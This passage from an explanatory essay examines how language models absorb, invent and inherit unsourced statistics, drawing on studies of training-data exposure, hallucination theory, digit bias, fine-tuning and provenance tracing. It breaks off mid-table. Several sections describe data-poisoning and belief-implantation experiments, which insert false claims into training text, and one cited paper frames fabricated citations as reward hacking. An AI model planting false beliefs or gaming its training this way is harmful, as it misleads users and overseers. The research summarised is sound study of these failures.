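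These document counts overstate the number of exposures. Only a third of the 300 relevant documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives such overcounting as a possible reason learning looks so slow in studies of natural text. In its own experiment, which inserted invented facts into the training text of 360-million-parameter models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

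The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact also depends on how developers train the model. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares ordinary 16-bit training with a cheaper 4-bit method and finds that the 4-bit method needs more exposures per fact. For most of training on natural text, the difference in recall appeared among facts that the models had seen 64 to 128 times.

So even a small model can learn a figure from hundreds of exposures. The 80% biodiversity figure had appeared in at least 348 documents by 2024, not counting ordinary web pages, which is roughly in that range. The comparison is loose, because a few hundred exposures in a corpus of several trillion tokens are much further apart than in a small experiment, and more of what the model learns from each one will fade before the next.

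Kandpal and colleagues also compared five training corpora and found that the same facts tended to be common in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If this is also true of unsourced statistics, models from different developers will tend to learn the same ones. Getting the same percentage from three chatbots would then be very weak evidence that it is right.

### Implanted false claims

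Measuring how common a falsehood is in existing text leaves some doubt about cause and effect, so several groups have added false claims to training data themselves. Alber and colleagues (2025) did this with medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, and harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so those tests would have missed the problem.

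A tiny share of a corpus can still be a lot of text. For example, 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 documents of 500 tokens each.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used comparable amounts in *Believe It or Not*. They further trained Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion parameters, on up to 40,000 documents supporting one false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims, ranging from plausible ones about recent news to blatantly false ones about the law of gravity. One numerical claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

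Models usually began to favor the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), though blatantly false claims took more. After training on the full set, the model also applied most of the claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing software for a smart oven. Its answers usually stayed consistent with the claims through four rounds of argument with another model.

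Telling a model to reason for longer had a negligible effect. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F. Across several model families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

Two of the variations are especially relevant to statistics that spread through citation. Using a wider variety of documents, while keeping their number fixed, made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly increased the model's use of the claim in related tasks. Changing the apparent credibility of the sources, by naming well-known institutions or removing all affiliations, had no strong effect. If ordinary pretraining works the same way, a model may learn a figure just as well from an anonymous blog as from a World Bank report.

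It may not work the same way. Slocum and colleagues concentrated their documents at the end of training, so no long stretch of other text followed during which the model could forget the claim. Their documents also contained long arguments for the claim, whereas most writers mention an unsourced statistic once without arguing for it.

#### A figure from real posts

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a false figure that people had actually spread. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The number came from a real source but its meaning had changed, as with the claim that irrigation "consumes" 70% of fresh water.

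The pair trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text in that run. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. They repeated the training three times and compared the results with answers from models trained on corrected posts or on neutral text.

The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13.

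A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately, and found that the models could learn either one without the other. Passages that combined the correct count of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the count as 183 but described the legal position correctly led to no such claims, although 42% of the answers contained 183.

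The models gave the exact number less often later in training. When Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, 22 of 48 replies gave 183 early in training, but only 3 of 48 did at the end. The replies did not become more accurate, since most were still above 100, or at least above 50, at the end. The posts did not cause all of this error, because models trained on neutral text also overestimated, often answering 133.

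A model can learn an unsourced claim from its training text without retaining the exact figure. It may no longer produce "80%" but still write that Indigenous territories hold "the vast majority" of the world's biodiversity. A search of its answers for "80%" would miss the unsupported claim.

### Tests on popular falsehoods

These experiments show what training can do under controlled conditions. Other researchers have asked existing models about falsehoods already in circulation. The best-known test is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models learn common falsehoods along with everything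 else.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that post-training with human feedback improved its score substantially. The model may therefore have learned both the misconception and the correct answer in pretraining, and post-training may then have made it more likely to give the correct one.

Recent work suggests that longer pretraining does not reliably solve the problem. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 saved at successive points in pretraining. They showed each version obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such, and then asked it to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance rose and fell from one version to the next instead of improving steadily, even though scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Larger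 models did better across the study's full set of tests, but their performance still swung in the same way on harder tasks. How well a base model separates what is true from what sounds true may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training.

Few tests have involved numbers. In one that did, reported in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about debunked racial claims in medicine, five times each. Every model produced debunked claims in some of its answers. One GPT-4 answer gave normal lung function in Black people as on average "10–15% lower" than in white people of the same age and size. Doctors had long used race-based lung formulas, so this figure was discredited rather than unsourced.

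The errors depended on the topic and the wording of the question. All the models correctly denied that white people have larger brains on average, but all described racial differences in skin thickness, which do not exist. They gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned race. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected the models on sensitive subjects where misinformation is well known. They could not check this because the companies did not disclose how they had trained the models. They tested versions from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make these errors.

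The implantation experiments and the studies by Omiye and colleagues and Wen and colleagues don't report results for a classic unsourced statistic, such as the "learning pyramid" percentages, which supposedly show how much people remember from reading, hearing or doing. The closest case is the bushfire count. What happens with a figure that has circulated for decades without data has to be inferred from these related cases.

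### Whether the figure or its correction wins

Training text repeats popular figures but also contains debunkings of them, so a model might learn that a figure is baseless.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, examined this for 12 disputed medical claims. They searched open training corpora for documents that mentioned both halves of a claim, such as vaccines and autism. They then had GPT-4o classify a sample of the documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The estimates for one corpus, Dolma, include these:

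| Claim | Supporting documents | Share of documents taking a side that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Ivermectin works against COVID | 27,000 | 30% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 330 | 66% |

The models' tendency to endorse a claim followed the share of documents supporting it more closely than the number. Three instruction-tuned models trained on open corpora all failed to deny the fluoride and magnet claims, which had the highest shares of support across the corpora. Models can apparently fail to deny a claim with only a few hundred supporting documents if hardly any documents refute it. This evidence is weak in some respects, since it covers 12 claims and older models, and the classifications rest on at most 100 documents per claim.

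If the pattern holds for statistics, debunkings protect models mainly against famous falsehoods. The search for the 80% biodiversity figure found only two documents that questioned it, so its share of support was about 99% until the critique appeared in 2024. The critique and its coverage must have lowered that share, but being newer gives them no extra weight, at least when developers shuffle pretraining documents into random order, as the developers of OLMo 3 did.

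The wording of a question also affects the answer. When Jia and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether there was any evidence that one thing caused another, 10% of the answers supported the claim. When they asked *how* the first thing caused the second, 31% did. Asking a chatbot why Indigenous territories hold 80% of the world's biodiversity similarly assumes that the claim is true.

#### Consistent errors and absent answers

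Models trained on contradictory text sometimes favour the correct answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined when this happens in models with up to 3 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answers half of the probability. The larger models gave them about 5 percentage points more than that when the errors were random, but about 7 points less when the errors followed a learnable pattern.

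An unsourced statistic looks more like the second case, since many pages give the same number. It is also harder for a model to correct than a mathematical error. A model can learn the rules of algebra from thousands of other problems, which makes it less likely to learn a wrong solution, but no other text implies the true percentage of biodiversity in a given territory.

Correcting an unsourced statistic can also reinforce it. An article that debunks the 80% figure normally has to quote it, which trains the model to produce "80%" after words about Indigenous territories and biodiversity. The surrounding words may teach the model that the claim is unsupported, but this helps only if it changes the model's answer. Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme form of correction by starting every document with a warning that its contents were false. One version of the warning also listed the false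 parts. The warnings made models learn blatantly false claims less strongly but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, although the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. This matters for unsourced statistics because most are plausible enough for people to repeat.

This test probably makes debunkings look less useful than they are. Each document had a short warning and then supported the claim for hundreds of words, whereas a real debunking argues against the claim throughout. The corrected bushfire posts, which replaced the false wording altogether, led to few claims about arrests.

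But those posts gave a true account, while someone correcting an unsourced figure can often say only that nobody knows the real number. A model that has learned "80%" then has no competing number to produce. This gives some support to Shankland's request that critics of the figure publish evidence-based replacements. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of correction in these experiments.

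#### Correcting a model afterwards

Further training does not always remove a false claim that a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. In one of their studies, more than 2,000 further training updates on text that did not mention the affected countries increased the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. This is hard to reconcile with the steady fading that Chang and colleagues measured, though the training conditions differed in many ways.

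Training on the true statements worked better, but only in direct comparisons, where the corrected models preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play a game in which a fixed rule chose one of eight cities based on their yes-or-no answers about the capital. The rule chose the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same correction without earlier false training. When the original training had mixed false statements with true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The web is closer to that mixture, so the 10.8% result is probably a worst case.

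According to *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), the best predictor of whether a model learns or retains an updated fact is how often the subject appeared in its original pretraining. Even for common subjects, the gains were often temporary. When the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same documents, its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

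Models can retain older material better. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry texts, it lost less of the material that was already familiar to it after pretraining. The study measured example answers rather than single facts, but it suggests that a figure repeated for decades will be harder to train out of a model than a recent correction.

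## How models invent figures they have never read

Models also produce figures that nobody has published, which repetition in the training text can't explain. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper that he and Kirsten Jack had written in 2018 (*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, 2026). According to the summary, which also got the paper's year wrong, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops for a mental health group in Manchester and for asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol, then analysed the participants' poems about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the paper contains no figure of 27%.

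Illingworth writes that he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper. He also finds that newer models make fewer mistakes and have mostly stopped giving him references that don't exist. He does not say whether he gave Claude the text of the paper, so the model may have had little more than a title to work from. It might also have learned "27%" from a report on another study of memory, but the figure would still be fabricated, since as far as anyone knows no text gave it as a result of this paper.

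### Why missing facts lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why pretraining leads to errors of this kind. They argue that generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid. A language model can be used as a classifier by accepting only statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. If it misclassifies many statements this way, it must also generate many errors.

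To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. They assume that the training text contains no errors. The judge takes a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

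model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

The reasoning behind the formula is short:

- Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the possible errors. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a total probability of at least *a*.
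- Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the training text. The model must then put a probability of at least *b* − δ on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are only |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.
- Together, these give an error rate of at least *a* + *b* − |V|/|E| − δ. The judge's own error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

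The two terms that weaken the bound are often small. One is small because wrong answers usually far outnumber right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. If the other term, δ, were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a constant would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally make such a simple improvement. Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

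The model's error rate therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to judge whether a statement is correct. For some facts, such as birthdays, this is close to impossible, because nothing else the model has learned about a person implies the date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

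### The singleton rate

For facts like birthdays, the theory gives an estimate of how often a model will be wrong. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely options and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

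error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The formula uses singletons to estimate how much is missing from the data, a method Alan Turing devised. If 200 out of 1,000 sampled questions appear only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next question will be new. The model may remember the answers to the singletons, but the bound reflects its errors on questions it has never seen, where it can only guess.

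Suppose 20% of the training examples about birthdays are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
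| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 points and the bound is uninformative. For large datasets, the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model could achieve, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

Statistics fit these conditions less well than birthdays do. A percentage is rarely arbitrary, since a model that has never read a rich country's literacy rate can still infer that it is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory ignores the size of errors. If the truth is 62%, it counts 61% as just as wrong as 5%, so it probably overstates how badly models do on numbers they can estimate. On the other hand, the theory assumes that every question has a correct answer, and for an unsourced statistic there may be no established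 answer.

Even so, the theory suggests that a model is more likely to make up a number when a user asks about an obscure study, a small town or a narrow industry, where the training text may contain the answer once or not at all. Many documents mention Einstein's birthday, so models seldom get it wrong, and they can learn a popular statistic from their training text in the same way.

### How a model can avoid guessing

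A model can avoid fabrication despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors. The bound still holds because the program says "I don't know" much more often than the training text does, which makes δ large. In the birthday example, a model that declined to answer the 20% of questions it had never seen would have a δ of roughly 20 points, which reduces the lower bound to zero.

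So a model can escape the bound if it stops imitating how often people answer in its training text. Post-training can teach it to do this, although pretraining works against it and the usual tests discourage it by giving no credit for "I don't know". In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

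If a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, abstaining more often also means withholding correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions incorrectly. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to discard 52% of its valid answers, or 39 of the 75 it gets right in every 100 questions. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to withhold.

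Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a model generally can't escape the bound by becoming badly calibrated in some other way, without abstaining. They use an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also produce false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. Their bounds don't depend on the size of the training corpus. In the earlier version, the guaranteed error rate shrank as the corpus grew unless one made an extra assumption, so a large enough corpus might have solved the problem.

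The proof assumes that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is often unrealistic, because a model that has learned arithmetic can tell a correct sum from an incorrect one without having seen either. It is more reasonable for the findings of an obscure study. The framework also treats a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. By that definition, an unsourced statistic that appears all over the web is a fact, so the theorems apply only to figures a model fabricates, not to those it inherits from its training text.

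#### Objections to the theory

Some critics argue that the theory puts too much weight on confidence. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), abstention can hide errors caused by a wrong internal model of the world, but it doesn't correct them. One of Kalai and colleagues' own examples is an error of this type, in which DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model was not missing a fact, and DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counted correctly. If DeepSeek-V3 had replied "I don't know", it would have avoided a false answer but would still have been unable to count the letters. The objection concerns the limits of abstention and doesn't contradict the bound itself.

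*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and incentives to guess, without separating them by experiment. Their theory therefore can't show how much of the problem better incentives would remove. Vempala, who worked on it with Kalai, called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The 27% figure shows why the causes are hard to separate. Claude may have known too little about the paper, or its training may have favoured summaries with a definite finding, and either could have led to the same sentence.

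### What shapes an invented number

A model that has no figure to recall still has to produce some digits, and experiments show that it produces some more often than others. One influence is how common each digit is in the training text. Many natural collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the chance that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew towards small digits in a 22-terabyte corpus used to train OLMo models.

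They then tested six open models on seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each. The correct answers, taken together, were chosen to contain all ten digits equally often, so an unbiased model would write each digit about 10% of the time. The models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. When Mistral-7B was asked for roots to the nearest whole number, almost 22% of the digits it wrote were 1s. When an answer was wrong, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small. For example, a Llama model asked for the last number in a sequence ending "1.81, 8.26" gave 1.81, but it answered correctly when the sequence ended in 1.05.

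Shao and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the later layers of the network, where some neurons (small processing units) strongly favour particular digits. Across digits, the strength of this preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the digit's frequency in the corpus. They then disabled the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits. For Mistral-7B on the roots task, this halved the share of 1s. Depending on the model and task, between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right.

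That is some evidence that the bias causes errors, but disabling the neurons changed overall accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so it must also have made some correct answers wrong. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the corpus caused the bias. Showing that would require changing the training data. They examined the neurons only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every problem they used had a correct answer that the model could calculate.

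It is also unclear how far the result carries over to percentages. Benford's law works best for quantities that range from very small to very large, such as populations or company revenues, while percentages mostly fall between 0 and 100, so a preference for small digits might affect invented sums of money more than invented survey results.

#### Favourite and round numbers

Models are also more likely to give some numbers than others when asked for a random one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured this by asking for a random whole number from 1 to N. Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly from the model instead of collecting thousands of replies. The calculation included the probability that the reply would end after the number, because otherwise the probability of answering 1 would include part of the probability of answering 17. The study covers small open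 models, and for 15 of them it compares the base model with a version trained to follow instructions.

In all 15 cases, the instruction-trained version spread its probability less evenly than the base version. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters gave most numbers a fairly similar chance, while the instruction-trained version answered 17 almost every time. Other models most often gave different numbers, including 14, 15 and 23, and the base version's probabilities did not predict which number would dominate after instruction training.

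The instruction-trained models also avoided round numbers. When the range was 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of ten about 92% of the probability they would have in an even spread. After instruction training, this fell to almost zero.

Invented percentages will not necessarily look like 27% or 43% instead of 30% or 40%, because a request for a statistic does not favour a number that looks random, as a request for a random number does. In *CBEval* (2024), models that graded student essays out of 100 preferred multiples of five, and gave 65 most often. Teachers often give such marks, so the models may have been following patterns in the text they had learned from. Invented statistics seem likely to follow the style of real ones on the same subject too, but no published experiment appears to have measured which percentages models invent.

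*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people usually understand round numbers as approximations, whereas a number like 52 implies precision. A writer who does not know the exact value can signal this by rounding. A model that writes "27%" without any data gives the same impression of precision as a researcher reporting a measurement. Illingworth similarly observes that such a figure makes a sentence feel checked.

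### When fine-tuning encourages fabrication

Companies often fine-tune a general model on text from their own field so that it writes like a specialist. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that this can make a model far more likely to invent figures. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned one version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and further trained another on 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 exercises in financial arithmetic.

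Each version then summarised 240 short financial passages, of which 80 came from companies' annual filings and the rest were artificial. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars, though some included percentages. Li and Liu used software to find amounts of money in the summaries that were not in the passages. These are the shares of summaries that it flagged:

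| Version of the model | Passages without amounts | Passages with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Before financial fine-tuning | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| After training on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| After further training on finance questions and arithmetic | 90.0% | 91.7% |

One passage reported that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142%, but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing left it out and gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million, none of which was in the passage.

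The results for passages without amounts are the most reliable, because any sum of money in those summaries must have come from somewhere else. For the other passages, the software sometimes flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly. Li and Liu report that this explains the original model's 11.7% rate, and it may have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates as well. The paper also reports two different overall rates for the last version, 98% in its abstract and 90.8% in its tables.

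This affects one of their main conclusions, that teaching a model arithmetic makes fabrication worse. The overall rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8% after the additional training, but the increase came entirely from passages with amounts, where the software was less reliable. For passages without amounts, the rate fell slightly.

Li and Liu tried to rule out the larger quantity of training data as an explanation. They trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its overall rate was only 64.6%. But that version often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for invented amounts. The large difference between the original and fine-tuned models is much better supported than the effect of the arithmetic.

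#### Where the invented amounts came from

The same amounts kept appearing in summaries of unrelated passages. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries after training on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% after the further training. Li and Liu call this template injection. They suggest that the models had learned to include revenue, growth and cash flow in financial summaries, and so supplied them when the passage did not. Li and Liu had the models always choose the most probable token, which makes repeated figures more likely than with the partly random choice that chatbots normally use.

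Li and Liu did not trace the eight recurring amounts they list to their source. The models may have memorised some of them from fine-tuning examples about other companies. Such a figure would be fabricated as a claim about the new company, even though the digits were copied. Digit bias may also have played a part, since seven of the eight amounts begin with 1. However, eight amounts are too few to show this, and the fine-tuning examples may simply have contained those amounts.

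The study tested one small, older model. Li and Liu expect that larger models might resist the effect better, or might invent figures that are more plausible and harder to detect.

Other research suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how long it lasts and what the examples contain. A 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others, cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on new information can reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later. One possible reason is that a model trained to state facts it has not yet learned also learns to answer without knowing. Li and Liu tested a different skill, whether a model keeps to a passage it is given, so the two studies do not directly confirm each other, but both suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model when to supply a fact as well as which facts to supply.

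Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned when Li and Liu used it, invented almost no amounts. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which post-training reduced hallucinations. The model learned to calculate from Li and Liu's arithmetic exercises, but these included no examples where the right response was to give no number. Li and Liu propose adding such examples to the training data but have not yet tested whether this works.

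## Telling an inherited figure from a fabricated one

Li and Liu could recognise invented amounts because they had the passages the models were summarising. When a chatbot gives a figure from memory, researchers have no such passage to compare it with, so they have to search the training text for the figure or infer its origin from how the model behaves.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, searched for the origins of many kinds of error. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine tasks, used software to pick out the false statements, and looked for some of these in training corpora. They sort errors into three types:

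- **Type A:** the training text contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training text contained the false statement, or a statement that loses its original meaning out of context.
- **Type C:** the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

Type B roughly corresponds to an inherited figure and Type C to a fabricated one. Type A means that the corpus contains the correct answer, which doesn't show where the wrong one came from. An error can be both Type A and Type B if the corpus contains both answers. An unsourced statistic usually has no established correct figure, so the choice is mostly between Type B and Type C.

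The rules for assigning errors differed by task:

| Errors examined | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages that don't exist | The package name in a corpus | Between 38% and 72% of names, depending on the model |
| Meetings between people whose lives didn't overlap | Both names in one document (Type B) | Rarely present |
| Wrong colleges for US senators | A Wikipedia article giving the right college (Type A) | Commonly present |
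| Unsupported statements in summaries | Whether the model distorted the text it was given or added something | 83% distorted, 17% added |
| Unsupported terms in simplified texts | The terms in a corpus | 65% of terms |

The package results come closest to counting inherited errors, but they probably overstate inheritance. Some of the invented names, such as "my_class" and "container", are so common in code that they would appear in almost any large corpus, whether or not the model had copied them. The meetings result is more convincing. An error counted as Type B if a document merely mentioned both people, and few errors met even that standard, so the models probably made up most of the meetings.

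HALoGEN also includes numerical tasks, such as asking how many planets start with the letter M and which ones they are. GPT-4 did best, but on average 63% of the items in its answers were wrong, counting both the number and the names. Alpaca did worst, at 94%. Another task asked for more items than exist, such as two continents containing the letter V, and GPT-4 answered 39% of these prompts when it should have declined. The paper's main text does not trace any of the numerical errors to training data. They are also counting and spelling errors by older models, so they provide little evidence about how a model comes to state a survey percentage.

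### Searching the training text

The most direct test is to search the corpus for the figure. This is possible for open models such as OLMo. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a response with 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about 4.5 seconds. It works in five steps:

1. For each position in the response, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the corpus. This is fast because its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a search works like looking up a word in a dictionary.
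2. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the response's length, or 23 matches for a typical response of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and response.

If a response contained "80% of the world's biodiversity", a user could match the phrase to web pages the model was trained on. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the response or as evidence that the response is true. For an unsourced statistic, a match shows that the model had an opportunity to learn the figure.

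Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because exact search misses paraphrases. A page might give the same figure as "80 percent", "four-fifths" or "eight out of ten species". *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 55% of the key phrases in one set of common search questions never occurred in the training corpus studied. One was "ubuntu project founder", though a large web corpus would almost certainly name Ubuntu's founder somewhere.

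A similar problem occurs with code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets whose variables had been renamed. With snippets longer than 15 tokens, it usually failed to rank the true source first because each new name broke up the matching text.

A looser search for a number near related words would catch more paraphrases, but someone would have to check each match, as Puy and colleagues did for the irrigation claims. That is feasible for a few thousand documents but much harder for a web corpus, where "80" and "biodiversity" may appear together for many reasons.

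### Estimating influence

Influence functions address the causal question that text search leaves open: how would the answer change if the model had trained without a particular document? Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect with a formula:

influence of document z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the document, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The score is high when parameter changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable, even if the two share no words.

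In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates against actual retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts for which the text offered some support, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had learned and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned only one half. They trained another model on the remaining text.

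Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had learned, about 40% of the first model's total. It still got the rest right, perhaps because it could infer them from related facts, because the answer was common, or because the filter had missed some sentences. A model can therefore give the right answer even after researchers have removed most of the text that states it.

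For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed text, the influence estimates often gave high ranks to sentences that didn't contain the whole fact. Even with the best method, only 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves of it. Many of the others mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. The models were small, and each was trained only once, although influence estimates can vary between training runs.

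*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that, for a model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary keyword search was better than the best influence method at finding documents that stated a fact. The influence estimates may still be right, since a document can affect an answer without stating it. But they are of limited use for diagnosis, because an influence method will rank some documents highest for any answer, even a fabricated one, and a high rank does not show that a document contained the number.

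### Tracing "vegetative electron microscopy"

Another approach is to compare models trained before and after a claim entered the training text. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, used this comparison to trace "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that sounds technical.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen from two unrelated mistakes. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

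Snoswell and colleagues gave several models extracts from the original papers and looked at how the models continued them:

| Model | Produced the nonsense phrase? |
|---|---|
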